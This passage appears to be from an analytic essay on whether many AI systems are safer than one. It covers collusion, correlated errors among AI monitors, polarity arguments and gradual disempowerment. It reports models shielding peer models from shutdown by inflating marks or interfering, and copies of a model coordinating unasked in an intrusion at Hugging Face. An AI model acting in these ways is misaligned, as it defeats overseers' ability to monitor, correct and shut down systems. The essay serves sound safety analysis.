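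Drexler makes a good case that collusion is preventable, but he has not shown that developers will prevent it. He wrote mainly about systems that answer questions, and companies have since turned to agents that remember their work, exchange messages and see the results of one another's actions. Many of these agents are copies of one model. Companies choose these conditions, which are on the left of his table, because they make agents more useful. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 copies of OpenAI's models coordinated without being asked, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face that no person had ordered.

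### Experiments on cooperation at people's expense

Economists have long studied a mild form of collusion in which sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published an experiment with simple learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not send each other messages and nobody had told them to cooperate. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices then gradually rose again. Profits fell as the researchers added more sellers, which fits Drexler's view that collusion gets harder as the number of participants grows, but they stayed above the competitive level.

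Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that agents running GPT-4 also arrived at high prices when instructed to seek long-term profit, though the instructions did not mention collusion. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of these instructions changed the prices a lot.

These agents were not trying to harm customers, and each was doing what its owner had asked. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems would band together against humanity, but better evidence about Drexler's conditions. Prices are public and sellers set them repeatedly, so the agents could respond to one another without a private channel. They exchanged no messages, so monitoring their messages would not have revealed an agreement.

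Experiments on whether models protect each other come closer to the danger Carlsmith describes. In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues gave models ordinary office tasks that, done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. Nobody asked them to protect the other model, but some gave it better marks than it deserved or interfered with the shutdown. They did so more often when they had a record of working well with it.

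The researchers designed these situations to bring out such behaviour, and a model might act this way because its training data contains many stories about loyalty. Protecting one other system from shutdown is also much easier than planning a takeover with millions of others. But the result is directly relevant to Drexler's proposal, in which AI critics have to report other AI systems to people. A critic could fail at this job just by being lenient towards the system it is checking, even if it has not joined a conspiracy.

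## Whether AI systems would keep one another in check

AI systems that check other AI systems would not necessarily all be lenient. In a mixed population, the systems that share people's goals might restrain the others, much as police and rivals restrain human criminals, whereas a single superintelligence would face no opponent of comparable strength.

### The polarity problem

In a draft essay, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether humanity should prefer one superintelligence or many. They suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning it shares humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth will be aligned, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think gives people better odds.

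Some argue that people might survive even if most AI systems were misaligned, as long as enough of them were aligned. They also argue that people could gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

The thought experiment relies on the law of large numbers. Over many independent trials, the share of successes settles close to the chance of success in each. If 100 independently built systems each had a 10% chance of being aligned, usually between 4 and 16 of them would be. But 100 copies of one model are a single trial, with a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none is. Humanity's odds with a population of copies are therefore the same as with a single superintelligence.

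Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for many systems tentative. They also assume that every surviving system seeks power and eventually becomes superintelligent. Systems closer to human level would need people's help for longer, which would make people more valuable as allies.

### Naam's case for plural AI

Ramez Naam prefers many systems for political reasons. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world, whose safety depends on the excellent design of one extremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Naam argues that plural societies have been more resilient and have done the most for people's welfare and freedom, so anyone who thinks AI is an exception should have to provide extremely strong evidence. Naam accepts that the plural world would have accidents, malicious use and unintended side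 effects.

In a November interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that members of the AI community would use AIs to check one another's systems. Wide access to AI would let defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. Competition between several companies would make a monopoly less likely, and models that anyone can download would make it less likely still.

Naam also says this view would change if there were good reason to believe that one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. The whole case depends on no single model posing such a risk, because a world with many AIs has many chances for one of them to go wrong.

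The parties, churches and companies that balanced one another in the past all consisted of people, who needed food, clean air and somewhere to live. Even bitter rivals had reasons to preserve these things. AI systems do not need them, so a balance of power between AIs might not protect people in the same way.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the dangers of a multipolar world, which has several centres of power, and of a world with only one. In a multipolar world, many actors might gain the means to launch attacks that threaten civilization, and they might fail to cooperate even when all would benefit. A single power could make its values permanent, attract ruthless people to its leadership and bring everything down with one accident. Even the prospect of a single winner is dangerous, because a country that expected a rival's AI project to take over the world might attack first. The essay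 concludes only that a multipolar world might be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

### Millidge on one AI god or many

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls a future with one dominant AI "monotheism" and a future with many powerful AIs "polytheism". Millidge's main argument for polytheism is that it gives people more than one attempt at alignment. If the first powerful AI takes control of everything, its developers have to get its goals right the first time, but if it is one of many, they can learn from its faults and do better with the next. Millidge doubts that the alignment researchers of 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without having seen a system like it, but a few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well.

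Millidge acknowledges that nobody could make sure every AI in a large population was aligned. Even a well-aligned population might gradually lose its values through competition or contact with other AIs.

People might not get to choose between the two worlds. Whether one AI leaves its rivals behind depends on how long its lead is compared with the time it takes to double its capability. If the followers improve at the same rate, the leader's advantage is

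2^(lead / doubling time).

Suppose one AI system is three months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader would be 1.4 times as capable as the rival if capability doubled every six months, but about 90 times as capable if it doubled every two weeks. Millidge thinks a runaway leader is unlikely because training a new model commonly takes three to six months. An intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling time and could make the same three-month lead decisive.

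A leading AI might also grow gradually until nobody could stop it. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually keeps growing until victory is certain. This rarely happens in games between people, because the weaker players ally against the leader. Millidge expects AIs to form such alliances too. However, he also thinks AIs might avoid the internal conflicts that limit the size of human empires, which would help a leader keep growing.

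Millidge adds that safety measures that stop a misaligned AI from taking over would also stop an aligned AI from removing its misaligned competitors. Such measures therefore favour a world of many AIs, whether or not that world is safer.

### An illustration with ten systems

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that there are ten equally powerful AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. (This is much more hopeful than Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, in which 10% was the chance of being aligned.) A single system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the ten go wrong independently, the probability that at least *k* of them are misaligned is

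Σ [10! / (j! (10 − j)!)] × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ʲ,

where the sum covers every *j* from *k* to 10.

| Misaligned systems needed for a catastrophe | Risk if the ten go wrong independently | Risk if the ten are copies that go wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 10% |

If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, ten independent systems are much more dangerous than one, because any of them could be misaligned. Ten are safer than one only if a catastrophe requires at least three to be misaligned. If it requires a majority, the risk almost disappears. If the systems are copies that fail together, their number makes no difference.

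Real systems would probably fall between complete independence and complete dependence, and even a little dependence matters a great deal. Suppose each of ten systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned, including a 2% chance of a shared fault that would misalign all ten, and their other faults are independent. The risk that at least six are misaligned is then about 2%, more than 100 times what it would be without the shared fault. Adding more systems would not bring it below 2%.

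### How often different models make the same mistakes

The best evidence on independence comes from tests that many models have taken. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, with more answer choices, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

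Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. So buying from several leading developers may add less variety than it seems to.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants. If the firms' choices were unrelated, all 20 would reject about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰). In the simulation, all 20 rejected about 20%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, since every firm was filling the same kind of job. But the result suggests that 20 AI monitors looking for the same fault could all miss it more often than they would if their errors were unrelated.

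AI monitors may also be biased towards systems like themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

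To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues built on a formula that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong, *c*, with how often this would happen by chance, *e*:

similarity = (c − e) / (1 − e).

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual rate is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this formula to account for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were. Across 130 models, similarity between different developers' models increased with ability. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and does not establish why the mistakes converge.

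AI models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions about future events to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), converts *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research. Part of the correlation also reflects events nobody could foresee. For example, two forecasters who sensibly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always be wrong by the same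 amount in the same direction.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots

This last problem affects the other studies too. Models can fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for how hard each question was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

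Suppose, for example, that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that two unrelated models each answer 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly. Each is right 70% of the time overall, so a method that ignores difficulty would predict that they are both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. The actual figure would be 70.5%. The models would look related even though neither had influenced the other and they had no common source.

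But Jo and colleagues found that their correction can also hide real similarity. The method judges how hard a question is only by how many models get it wrong, so it classes questions in a blind spot shared by all the models as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated. Their similarity became visible once models from other companies were added. For the wider set of models, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether shared errors came from hard questions or from a shared blind spot.

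Why the AIs agree matters less for safety than the fact that they do. If a dangerous fault is hard for every AI to notice, it will get past ten different monitors as easily as ten copies of one. The reason they agree does affect the remedy. More varied training could remove a shared blind spot, but it might not help if the fault is inherently hard to find, and people would then need better tests.

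Giving a wrong answer in an exam is also very different from having a misaligned goal. Models that make the same mistakes in chemistry could still react differently to a chance to gain power. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether AI monitors would miss the same things than of whether many systems would turn against people together.

### Few models behind many agents

AI products are more varied than the models they run on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini.

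Suppose the ten systems in the illustration are copies of three models, four of one and three of each of the others, and each model has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. Six or more systems are then misaligned only if at least two of the models are. The chance of that is 2.8%, much lower than the 10% for a single model but almost 200 times the risk with ten independent systems. If three misaligned systems are enough for a catastrophe, any one of the models can cause it alone, and the risk is 27%.

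Buyers have little reason to correct this lack of variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who found that a shared method of judging candidates can seem best to each organisation but leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would. A company that picks the best available agent gets the full benefit of its choice, while everyone shares the harm from reduced variety.

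### Attack and defence in computer security

How many systems have to go wrong depends on whether the others can stop them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between a leading AI and one that follows it. The leader needs time *A* to prepare an attack, the follower needs time *D* to prepare a defence, and the follower is *L* behind. The leader wins if

A < L + D.

The essay's calculation leaves out the time each AI needs to become powerful enough to take part, because it assumes this time is the same for both. In one example, the follower is about 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence takes about 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. If the follower is about 15 days behind and an attack takes about 30 days, the leader has only a 0.3% chance of winning.

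A defence that is quicker to prepare than an attack can still come too late. Having many developers helps if it shortens the gap between them. But the model's defender protects only itself, and an AI that secured its own computers against a rival might not protect hospitals, power stations or people.

In computer security, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little and that defenders may gain it as both invest more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker finds ten of them at random. If the owner has found and fixed only one, the attacker is certain to get in. If the owner has fixed 90, there is still a 67% chance that the attacker has found at least one of the other ten. The chance falls to 10% with 99 fixed and to zero with all 100 fixed, so most of the reduction comes from fixing the last ten flaws.

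AI agents make this kind of thorough search much cheaper, which supports Naam's argument for giving defenders wide access. Attackers can use the same agents, so the result depends on who searches first and how quickly owners install the fixes. Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage, especially if they have AI security engineers, but suspects that a full superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. Other systems are therefore most likely to be able to contain a rogue one when it is not far ahead of them.

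### Nielsen on the power that AI gives to anyone

The case that AI systems would keep one another in check is weaker for biology than for software, because a software repair can reach millions of computers in a day, while factories have to make a vaccine and nurses have to give it to each person. The physicist Michael Nielsen warns that attack and defence need not be equally difficult. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that people focus too much on whether a superintelligence would escape control, and that the deeper danger is the power it would give to whoever used it.

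Nielsen's central question is whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that such technologies exist. Nobody knows of one today, but AI that sped up science might find one. An aligned AI might refuse to help, but Nielsen expects other people to build versions that would help. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking dangerous pathogens.

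Some people would want that help. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the end of the world and made large amounts of the nerve gas sarin. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than it intended. If only one person in ten million would use a weapon that could end civilization, a billion AI users would include about 100 such people.

In such a world, someone could cause a catastrophe using an AI that isn't misaligned, and only one attempt has to succeed. Having more developers can increase this risk. Suppose that ten companies each have safeguards that fail against 1% of dangerous users, and that the failures are independent. A dangerous user who tries all ten has a 9.6% chance of getting help from at least one. This is the main weakness in the argument that having many AI systems is safer than having one, and it falls under the condition that Naam says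 would change his view.

But having many AI systems doesn't require giving many people access to dangerous abilities. Many companies could offer competing models that all refuse the same few kinds of biological work, or do that work only for approved laboratories. Nielsen's own best objection to his scenario is that society has other barriers, such as control of the equipment for making genetic material, screening of orders, and the police. With these barriers, more things have to go wrong before a catastrophe can happen. He thinks they will work in the short term but doubts that institutions can keep up as AI improves.

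Nielsen favours building up institutions and defences outside the AI companies, and does not conclude that one power should control AI. A single superintelligence might be able to suppress every recipe for ruin, but humanity would then depend entirely on that system's goals.

### Bargains and wars among AI systems

Even if no AI could defeat the others, people might not benefit from the balance. Two countries can be at peace because they have agreed to divide a third. Millidge suggests that evenly matched AIs could end their stalemate in an obvious way, by sharing resources in proportion to their power. People would then get a share only if they had power of their own or an ally with some.

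"The Polarity Problem" supposes that ten equally powerful AIs, one of them aligned with humanity, divide everything equally. Humanity's ally then gets a tenth of the world's resources for certain, instead of a 10% chance of getting everything. The guaranteed tenth is much better for people who mainly want to survive.

The other nine might prefer to take the ally's share. If they were sure to win and then divided everything equally, each would go from 10% of the total to 11.1% of whatever survived the fighting, so they would gain as long as the war destroyed less than a tenth of the total. The ally is therefore safest if it can make an attack too destructive to be worthwhile, or if some of the nine need its help against the rest. Strong defences protect the minority in this case, as well as protecting the majority from a single rogue system.

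AI systems might also be able to make agreements that none of them could break, for example by jointly building a successor that carried out the terms. The group would then behave much like a single superintelligence whose goal was a compromise between its members' goals. If no member cared about people, the compromise would not protect people. The systems could negotiate such agreements openly as representatives of companies or governments, unlike the secret collusion that Drexler hopes to prevent.

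If bargaining failed, AI systems might fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs, even if many of them were aligned. People are easier to harm than AIs, since a war that ruined harvests or poisoned the air could kill billions while leaving computers and solar panels working. Better alignment would not remove this danger because, as Nielsen points out, AIs that faithfully served hostile governments would take on those governments' conflicts.

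The risk of war also lasts as long as the balance does. Suppose that a world of many AIs has a 1% chance of a catastrophic war each year. If the alternative is a single system with only a 10% chance of being aligned, the accumulated risk of war stays below the risk from that system for about 229 years. If the single system has a 90% chance of being aligned, the accumulated risk of war exceeds the system's risk in the eleventh year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why optimists about alignment can reasonably prefer one system while pessimists prefer many. They also show how much it would help to make war between AIs less likely.

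Small states have influence in a coalition because larger ones want their votes, trade or territory. People would have similar influence only while AI systems depended on them. They could lose it even if power remained evenly balanced among the AIs.

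## How people could lose control without a takeover

Companies and governments have to take account of people partly because they cannot run without them. If these institutions came to rely on AI systems to do the work instead, people could lose their influence step by step, even if no system attacked anyone and nobody had planned it. This process is called gradual disempowerment. It requires many AI systems at work throughout society, but none of them has to be a superintelligence.

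### Getting what can be measured

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure.

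People therefore give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month and victims report half of them. Preventing 100 crimes would lower reports from 500 to 450. Making the reporting form so tedious that only a quarter of victims finish it would lower reports to 250 without preventing any crime. A system that searches thousands of policies for the largest fall in reports will rank the tedious form higher.

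Christiano expects that people can correct this for a while, for example by also surveying victims. But as the systems become more complex, people will need AI to make the corrections, and that AI will also need a measurable target. In the scenario he calls "going out with a whimper", companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors still own shares, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a time.

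The second half of his account is closer to a takeover. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, and they would behave well as long as that gained them more influence. The danger comes when society can no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many automated systems go wrong at once, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. People could also lose control without a visible disaster, for example if military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

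### The production web

Christiano's account depends on what people ask AI systems to do. The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

In Critch's main story, software companies sell an assistant that recommends profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that rely on it fully can make deals faster, and their rivals have to copy them or fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can make everything they need. Critch calls this network a production web. Its companies replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages, and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators then lose the records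 they need to track what the companies do.

People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Even board members cannot tell whether a company is serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

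Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too and keep up with the transactions, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries use looser rules to attract companies, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, because competition pushes towards automation no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will catch up, but the group still gets there.

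If Critch is right, correcting or shutting down one company would achieve little, since another would take its place. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. The story is more convincing about how companies come to leave people out of their decisions than about how people go extinct. Keeping people alive would take only a small share of a rapidly growing economy's resources, and the companies' owners would have every reason to insist on it while they still could.

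### Economies, cultures and states that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to society as a whole. It argues that people influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need human work and thought, and this influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

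People can buy things because companies need workers and pay them wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI replaced most workers, wages would largely disappear and strikes would have little effect. Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers, because AI systems can work without rest and developers can copy them. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers depend on AI even sooner.

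Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture has depended on people to spread it. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm those ideas could do. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to cultural works, so an ideology that was disastrous for people could survive without human followers. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for other models, and later models from other companies could easily slip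 into the same character.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect in other countries. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that treats its people badly enough risks a revolution. Automated forces and surveillance could remove both of these limits on government power. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft and explain the laws.

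### Why one institution may not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using whichever of the three still serves people to correct the others can move the problem somewhere else.

| Problem | Repair | What the repair puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their wages. | The state pays them from taxes on AI. | People depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes. |
| AI-made culture harms people. | The state regulates what AI may publish. | The government gains control over what voters read and hear. |
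| The state stops listening. | Citizens vote directly on more decisions. | Policy becomes more exposed to manipulation through culture. |

The damage can also spread when companies use their money to influence laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A company that has grown rich by replacing workers could pay for lobbying and advertising against limits on automation, and then grow even richer.

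But the same connections also let one institution correct another. Voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes AI companies and uses the money to pay for schools and independent news. The outcome depends on which institution weakens first. Political correction should work best early, while governments still need people as taxpayers and soldiers. A society that waited until most people were out of work would have a weaker state with which to correct the economy.

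### Whether a slow decline is existential

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like the takeover in Bostrom's argument. An accumulative one begins with smaller harms that weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos and surveillance have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The earlier damage has left society unable to organise a response to an attack from which it might otherwise have recovered.

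Kulveit's scenario also builds up slowly, but it needs no trigger or collapse. Infrastructure could keep working and GDP could keep growing while people lost their ability to influence either. Under the definition used here, that loss would be an existential catastrophe only if it were drastic and permanent.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. This explains how a crisis could spread everywhere, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on this distinction. Handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment if people can still overrule the systems, replace them, or change the institutions that use them. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose all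 of these options.

One way people could lose control is by forgetting how to do the work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain in which human judgment comes to seem slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more, people get less practice, and eventually nobody can challenge the decisions. Suppose an electricity network has 100 engineers who can run it without AI and needs at least 40. If it hires no new ones and 10% leave each year, fewer than 40 will remain after nine years. Customers wouldn't notice, because the AI would keep supplying electricity.

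The country could still recover by training more engineers, as long as someone could teach them and the AI kept working in the meantime. Recovery would be much harder if hospitals, banks, farms and the army had all passed the same point. Christiano argued in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because they would have no alternative to the systems they relied on and because the systems would be able to stop them. Without an alternative, reversal would already be difficult, and resistance from the systems could make it impossible.

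People would therefore have the best chance of stopping the decline while they could still do essential jobs themselves and the police and armed forces were still mostly human. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. It is hard to know how much time is left, though. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces may not notice small losses of human control until they have given up their authority.

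Matthew Barnett questions whether such a decline would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. A peaceful loss of relative power could be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants could still vote and work. If people permanently lost their say to AI systems, the outcome would count as an existential catastrophe here even if it were comfortable, though one could still argue about how bad it was.

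### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against the theory in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He considers it about a tenth as likely as either of these that everyone loses control even though AI is aligned.

Davidson's main reason is that aligned AI would tell people what was happening. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people could agree to slow down. These people would not want to lose their own power, and truthful AI advisers would warn them and help them negotiate. Davidson also thinks handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI were wiser and less selfish than the people it replaced.

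Davidson himself describes how the theory could still come true if people don't want to hear warnings. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs, people might prefer AI systems that played down the long-term risks, and companies would sell them those systems. People who profited from handing over control would adopt beliefs that justified it. Those who insisted on truthful AI would use less of it, start fewer companies and gradually lose ground.

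It also matters whom an AI is aligned with. A ministry's AI could faithfully pursue the ministry's targets without serving the minister or the public. A company director who fully understood the danger might still automate, because stopping alone would only lose customers to a competitor. Good advice helps with this only if it leads to an agreement that all the competitors keep.

Davidson further argues that partly aligned AI would not stay that way for long. During the decline, people could set millions of very fast AI systems to work on alignment. If these were trustworthy enough to make progress, each generation would help to align the next. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. The argument is strong if companies ask for AI that is honest and serves people's long-term interests, but weaker if companies and customers are satisfied with AI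 that does what they ask, because they would then see no fault to correct.

Davidson's other reason for optimism is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. The military example and Christiano's account both suggest that people might not respond before it is too late. But the extra time helps if people know what to look for, and they would not have it in a sudden takeover.

Even if Davidson is right that a few people would keep their power, the theory still describes how everyone else could lose theirs. Companies and governments could stop needing most people without any leader planning a coup. Nearly all of humanity would then have lost control of its future, and if the loss were permanent, it would arguably be an existential catastrophe too.

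### Whether owners would keep control

People will own the AI systems, at least at first. Davidson points out that the profits would go to the owners even if nobody earned wages, and that AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned their own income, governments could tax more than half of it. When Rob Wiblin interviewed David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, he similarly objected that if people own all the AI systems, they receive whatever the systems earn.

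How fast people would lose ground to companies that served no human owner depends on how much people spend. Suppose that such companies start with 1% of the world's wealth, that all wealth earns a 10% return each year, and that the companies reinvest everything while people spend part of their returns. (These figures are invented.)

| Share of their returns that people spend | Growth of people's wealth each year | Time until the companies own half of everything |
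|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 99 years |
| 10% | 9% | About 500 years |
| 1% | 9.9% | About 5,000 years |

Competition alone would therefore disempower people slowly. Even in the first row, people would be about 120 times richer after 99 years, though they would own only half of the total. Their disempowerment would be relative, and would become absolute only if the price of land, food or energy rose faster than their wealth. But an AI-driven economy might grow much faster. If returns were 100% a year and people spent half of them, the companies would own half of everything after only 16 years.

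The calculation also assumes that ownership will continue to bring control. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and a state that no longer needed most people might enforce them less carefully. Christiano describes investors who keep their shares but cannot tell how their money is used. Millidge, in an essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, draws a different lesson from the aristocracy than Barnett does: English landowners had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began, but still lost their power to entrepreneurs.

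Voters could similarly keep their legal rights while losing real influence. British monarchs still formally assent to every law but have long had almost no say in what the laws contain. However, people who can see that they are losing control usually resist. The monarchs gave up much of their power after a civil war and a revolution, so their history is weak evidence that legal owners or rulers would lose power without a struggle.

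### Earlier automation and resistance to it

Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries, and people have generally become richer and found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may not continue with AI, because earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate. AI could do both, as well as the new jobs that automation creates.

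This reply holds only if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything. The models of 2026 still had large gaps in their abilities, and people could keep a lot of influence by doing jobs that AI could not. If people did only 5% of the work but nothing could run without it, a strike would still stop everything. People would therefore be in a stronger position if expert AI systems had such gaps than if they had none. But the gaps would have to be in essential work, and developers have a strong incentive to close those gaps.

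Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit for treating society as passive. He accepts that harms can reinforce one another but argues that both scenarios leave out the social reactions that would slow the harms down. The English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 when the machines threatened their livelihoods. Today's workers at risk include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also thinks disempowerment would probably proceed at different speeds in different countries. The European Union's protections for workers, for example, might soften the shock.

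History supports Jedlička's claim that people will resist, but offers less evidence about whether they will succeed. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. If so, protests would be most effective before governments had automated their police and armies. Differences between countries could also help, because a country that kept human control could show others how. To do so, it would have to withstand competition from countries that did not keep control.

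### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The economic part of the theory predicts that labour's share of income will fall towards zero. At the start of 2025, Kulveit and colleagues reported that the US share had stayed at around 60% for more than a century. This is only slightly reassuring, because in a simplified model from the same paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Good wages could therefore occur either in a safe economy or in one partway through this process. A fall in employment would be equally hard to interpret, since recessions and trade also cause job losses.

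The evidence that companies are delegating work is clearer. By May 2026, for example, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's new code. AI companies probably adopt AI faster than most, so this figure is weak evidence about banks or ministries. It also doesn't measure whether the engineers could still do the work themselves or would notice if the AI did it badly.

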